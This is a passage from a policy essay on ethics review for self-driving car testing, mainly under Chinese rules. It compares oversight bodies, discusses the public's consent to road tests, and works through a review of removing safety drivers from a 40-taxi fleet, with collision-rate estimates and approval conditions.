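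Two members may decide alone under a simplified procedure if the risk is no greater than the routine risks of daily life. If either has doubts, the case goes to a full meeting. The traffic risk people are used to comes from cars driven by licensed humans, and the test is meant to establish whether the test car is equally safe. A driving company therefore can't rely on that everyday risk to show that its test qualifies for the simplified procedure.

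### When outside experts must look again

Seven kinds of research need a second review after the committee approves them. A provincial authority or a national ministry must convene at least five outside experts, and two-thirds of them must agree. Members of the original committee may not take part. The authority normally replies within 30 days, and follow-up reviews take place at least every six months.

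The seventh item on the list is the development of highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks. It does not mention driving, but on a plain reading it covers a Level 4 taxi. A Level 2 system fits less clearly because a driver supervises it, and Level 3 is an intermediate case.

A project is exempt from expert re-examination if the state already has to approve it and compliance with ethical requirements is a condition of that approval. An approval that covered only braking, sensors and safety management would not seem to qualify. *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that a mandatory national safety standard due in July 2027 will replace a voluntary one from 2024. The new standard will require companies to manage safety throughout a vehicle's life, according to *China unveils first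 mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026). That duty overlaps with ethics review, but a company could manage a risk competently without anyone having asked whether it should impose that risk on a particular neighbourhood.

The word "development" leaves another gap. A company that removes safety drivers to learn how its cars perform is plainly still developing them, but once it runs a paid service with settled software, it could claim that the research is over. The Chongqing Science and Technology Bureau's guide to ethics review (2024) is broader and expressly covers the management, supply and use of artificial intelligence as well as research. Changan is testing its Level 3 saloon in Chongqing, so the guide's wording could matter there.

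### The driving guidelines of July 2025

China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethics guidelines for research on driving automation on 23 July 2025. It acted through the artificial intelligence subcommittee of the national science ethics committee, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation*. The guidelines appear to be advisory, because the ministry offered the same subcommittee's 2024 guidelines on brain-computer interfaces to institutions and researchers for reference. They may still have indirect force, since the 2023 Measures require research to comply with ethical norms and an ethics committee could refuse a project that departed from the guidelines.

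Like the German commission's rules, the guidelines put human life first, and this covers people both inside and outside the vehicle. If a crash is unavoidable, the system should try to minimise harm to people. The guidelines also assign responsibility by level of automation. The table combines the accounts in *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* (Wang, 2025) and *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* (Li, 2025).

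| Level | Who is responsible | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Human driver | Drives, and must be able to cancel automated control immediately |
| 3 and 4 | Developer, manufacturer or driver, depending on the circumstances | May have to respond when the system asks for help |
| 5 | Generally the system | May intervene in special situations, and then takes on responsibility |

Treating Levels 3 and 4 together leaves the hardest cases unresolved, because a passenger in a Level 4 taxi has not agreed to take over and may be unable to drive. Software cannot pay compensation or stand trial, so the entry for Level 5 makes sense only if a company or person answers for the system, as the tracing condition of meaningful human control requires.

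The guidelines call for risk monitoring and emergency arrangements that let the people responsible detect a danger and intervene in time. They also call for tests of mileage, decision response times and "ethical learning mechanisms" in fully automated vehicles. Li's account gives no pass mark for any of these. Response times are fairly easy to measure, but "ethical learning" needs a definition before two laboratories could test it the same way.

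Developers should also document their algorithms and models and make them accessible, to protect the public's right to know. This is a lot to ask of an industry in which Tesla treats even the frequency of remote driving as a trade secret, and advisory guidelines cannot compel a company to disclose this material. The rule on advertising is easier to apply. GMT8 Press' *Publication of the "Guidelines for Research and Development Ethics of Autonomous Driving"* (2025) reports that the guidelines prohibit false claims about what a system can do. Gong Ke, a member of the national ethics subcommittee, told Wang that competition may tempt companies to exaggerate their technology or conceal its risks. An ethics committee could therefore ask to see the product's name and sales material along with its test results. It might look for names that encourage too much trust, which was NHTSA's concern about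 "Autopilot".

### Newer rules, and little evidence of practice

In spring 2026 ten government departments issued separate measures for artificial intelligence. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation. The measures keep the committees and the 30-day limit, and highly autonomous systems that pose safety risks remain on the list for expert re-examination. They mainly add a network of service centres that can review projects for organisations with no suitable committee. This helps small companies, but a centre that depended on commissioned reviews would have some reason to please its clients. The measures bar a centre from doing both the first review and the re-examination of the same project.

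Committees must now check whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in the basic operation" of a system. A stop button or a remote assistant could meet this test only when there is time to act, as with the EU's rule on human oversight. A committee would have to define "basic operation", or it might accept a button that is useless in the situations that worry it most. The measures also call for logs detailed enough to trace a decision through the data, the model and the system.

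In November 2026 the science ministry published guidelines for intelligent robots that are more explicit about the role of people. Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation* reports that developers of highly autonomous robots must define where a human has to confirm an action. IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则* adds that humans bear ultimate responsibility for design, development and deployment. That is a better principle than assigning responsibility to a Level 5 system. But driving has its own guidelines, and a rule for robots in general may not override them.

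Little is known about how well the committees work. Organisations have to register their committees with a national platform and report to it each year, but the Measures do not require them to publish individual decisions, so outsiders cannot tell how often a committee has refused a driving project or what conditions it set. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported that the industry ministry began a pilot programme in May 2026 to explore practical ways to carry out the reviews. The programme suggests that officials were still working out how to put the system into practice more than two years after the first Measures took effect.

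The organisation that ran the project also has the primary duty to investigate violations, which anyone may report. Higher authorities take over if the organisation or the people in charge of it come under suspicion. Starting a project without approval or going beyond what was approved can bring penalties under other laws.

### Checklists, company boards and research boards

ISO 39003:2023 is an international standard that gives guidance on ethical considerations in the safety of autonomous vehicles. A company can use it as a checklist during design and record how it has dealt with each issue. This takes little effort and may help designers spot an issue while they can still change the product. But the standard does not prescribe which outcome the software should choose. No outside body has to review the company's answers either, so a team can complete the checklist without delaying its launch.

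A company's own safety or ethics board can do more, because it may see internal data long before a regulator does and can meet the same day. But the company gives the board its authority and can take it away. Some boards include outside advisers, who may be frank but often have no vote on a launch. After Waymo refused to keep its cars off Austin's roads during school bus hours, the school district could not appeal to any board with power over the company.

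Unlike many company boards, research ethics boards can stop the work they review. In the United States, an *institutional review board* can refuse or halt a study, and the institution's managers cannot overrule a refusal. The board needs at least five members, including one from outside the institution. But the federal rules mainly cover research that the government funds or conducts, so a company testing cars with its own money normally falls outside them. Even in a funded study, people count as research subjects only if researchers collect certain data about them, such as recordings of a safety driver's gaze. This usually excludes pedestrians whom the car merely passes.

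A company may not need an ethics board's approval to run self-driving software on a public street, even though university researchers normally need it to test the same software with two dozen drivers in a simulator, where no one can be hit by a car.

| Arrangement | Independent of the developer? | Can it stop a project? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese organisation's committee | Partly; the organisation sets it up and funds it, with some outside members | Yes |
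| Chinese expert panel | Yes, but government authorities organise it | It can withhold the approval that listed projects need |
| ISO 39003 | No | No |
| Company safety or ethics board | Usually not | Only if the company gives it that power |
| Research ethics board | Partly; it often belongs to the institution that does the research | Yes, but it rarely has authority over commercial road tests |

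### Whether road testing is an experiment on the public

Companies test self-driving vehicles on public roads because simulations and closed tracks cannot reproduce everything that happens there. They expect to find faults during these tests, when other people are close enough to be hit. Medical researchers who give patients an unproven treatment normally need their informed consent, and the patients can withdraw. Nobody asks pedestrians to consent to a road test, and they can avoid it only by staying off the street.

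*Generation and Governance of Ethical Risks in Autonomous Driving*, a Chinese paper, argues that putting self-driving cars on the road has forced society to become a test laboratory. It attributes this to slow regulation, misleading marketing and conflicts over road permits. It recommends that governments openly treat the introduction of the cars as a social experiment, measure public acceptance as well as technical performance, and give affected people a part in the decisions. It does not conclude that testing should stop.

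Defenders of road testing can reply that nobody consents individually to the dangers of traffic. Learner drivers practise on public roads without their neighbours having a veto, and no road test could take place if every pedestrian had one. Governments decide on everyone's behalf by licensing drivers and vehicles. Delay may also lead to more deaths in ordinary crashes, among people who did not consent to the delay. Liu Xilong, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Li that widespread use of current technology could reduce accidents tenfold.

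Liu's figure is a forecast of the benefits, and it cannot by itself justify the tests that are supposed to confirm it. The people who bear the risk are also often different from those who gain. Residents along a test route are exposed now, while most of the benefit would go to later road users, many of them in other cities. Learner drivers also usually have a supervisor in the next seat, and their mistakes affect one car at a time, whereas a software fault can affect the whole fleet.

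The argument from licensing is more persuasive, but its strength depends on what the authority examined. Arizona did not ask Uber to submit anything before the tests that killed Elaine Herzberg, so the state's permission was weak evidence that anyone had weighed the risk to her. A licence is a better substitute for consent when officials have seen the evidence, residents could object, and the authority can withdraw permission.

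US rules allow doctors to test certain emergency treatments on patients who are too ill to consent. Researchers must first consult the community and publish their plans, and an ethics board must approve the study. Driving companies could likewise consult the community and publish their plans. But the emergency treatment must offer patients a prospect of benefit, while a pedestrian gains nothing from being near a test car. A committee should therefore accept much less added risk for the pedestrian than it might for a dying patient.

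### Removing safety drivers: a worked review

Suppose a company is testing 40 taxis, each with a safety driver, in one district of a Chinese city and wants to remove the drivers. This would make the cars highly autonomous in a setting where they could kill someone, so the proposal should go to a full committee meeting and then to outside experts. The company might also need permission from transport officials. The transport ministry issued separate guidelines in 2023, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

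The company reports 2 million kilometres without a crash. During that distance the safety drivers took over 400 times. Engineers replayed each case in simulation and concluded that the car would have hit something in 12 of them:

**2,000,000 km ÷ 12 = one prevented collision every 167,000 km**

If each taxi drives 200 kilometres a day, the fleet covers 8,000 kilometres a day. Without drivers to take over, it could have a collision about every three weeks. The fleet's crash-free record reflects both the cars and their drivers, so the committee should ask for the takeover records first.

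The engineers then correct the 12 faults, and the fleet drives another 500,000 kilometres without a takeover of this kind. At the old rate, about three would have occurred. If such events are independent, the chance of seeing none is about 5%, so the corrections probably helped, but the result gives little idea of how much. To be 95% confident that an event happens less than once in a given distance on average, the fleet must drive about three times that distance without one. To show a rate below one in a million kilometres, the 40 cars would need to drive 3 million kilometres without such a takeover, which would take just over a year. A major software change would weaken the earlier evidence, since the new version might behave differently.

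Takeovers also do not reveal faults that the safety driver failed to notice and that caused no harm. The committee would also need evidence from other tests.

| What the committee needs to know | Evidence | Possible condition |
|---|---|---|
| What the safety drivers prevented | Records of all 400 takeovers, with a sample that outside engineers replay | Drivers stay on roads where the cars still need them |
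| What the car does when it misreads a scene and does not ask for help | Track tests with people crossing unexpectedly or lying beside the car | After any contact, the car stays still until a person has checked around it |
| Whether remote staff can handle a surge | A drill in which all 40 cars request help at once | A maximum number of cars per assistant |
| Who is exposed to the risk | Routes, times and near misses, with separate counts for children, cyclists and other groups | No driverless cars near schools at the start and end of the day |
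| What residents know and think | Public notices, a meeting and a record of complaints | Monthly publication of crashes and blocked roads |
| Who can stop the fleet | A named manager and deputy, and a timed drill | Either can stop it without approval from the commercial side |

The committee could approve a smaller trial than the company wants. It might allow five cars to run without drivers, by day and at no more than 40 km/h, while the other 35 keep their drivers. A car's braking distance at 40 km/h is less than half what it is at 60 km/h. Five cars cover 1,000 kilometres a day, so even if the corrections had no effect, the company could expect a collision about every five and a half months instead of every three weeks. But evidence about driverless operation would build up more slowly.

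If all seven committee members attended, five would have to agree. Four of five outside experts would then have to approve the committee's opinion. The experts would judge whether it was lawful and reasonable, so they would need the takeover records as well as a summary of them. The Measures would require another review within about six months, but the committee could ask for one after the first 50,000 kilometres, which five cars would reach in 50 days.

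Some events should bring the project back sooner. The 2023 Measures require the project leader to report changes that may alter the ethical risk. According to IT之家, the robot guidelines call for a new risk assessment after a major technical update, an increase in autonomy or a change of use, and for a new ethics review if necessary. For this fleet, the committee could write the following triggers into its approval:

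- If a car touches a person, all driverless driving stops that day. It resumes only after the committee has seen the recording up to the car's final stop.
- If new software changes how the cars predict or respond to people, safety drivers return until the company has repeated the relevant tests.
- If the company wants more driverless cars, night driving, a higher speed or a new district, it applies again.
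- If each remote assistant is to serve more cars, the company repeats the drill first.
- If a car blocks an ambulance or twice fails to ask for help when it should have, the committee meets within a week.

The company may object that such triggers would delay urgent safety corrections. The committee can mostly address this by letting the company make the trial more cautious at any time without approval. The company could immediately put the drivers back, lower the speed limit or take the cars off the road, then apply to resume once it had tested the correction.
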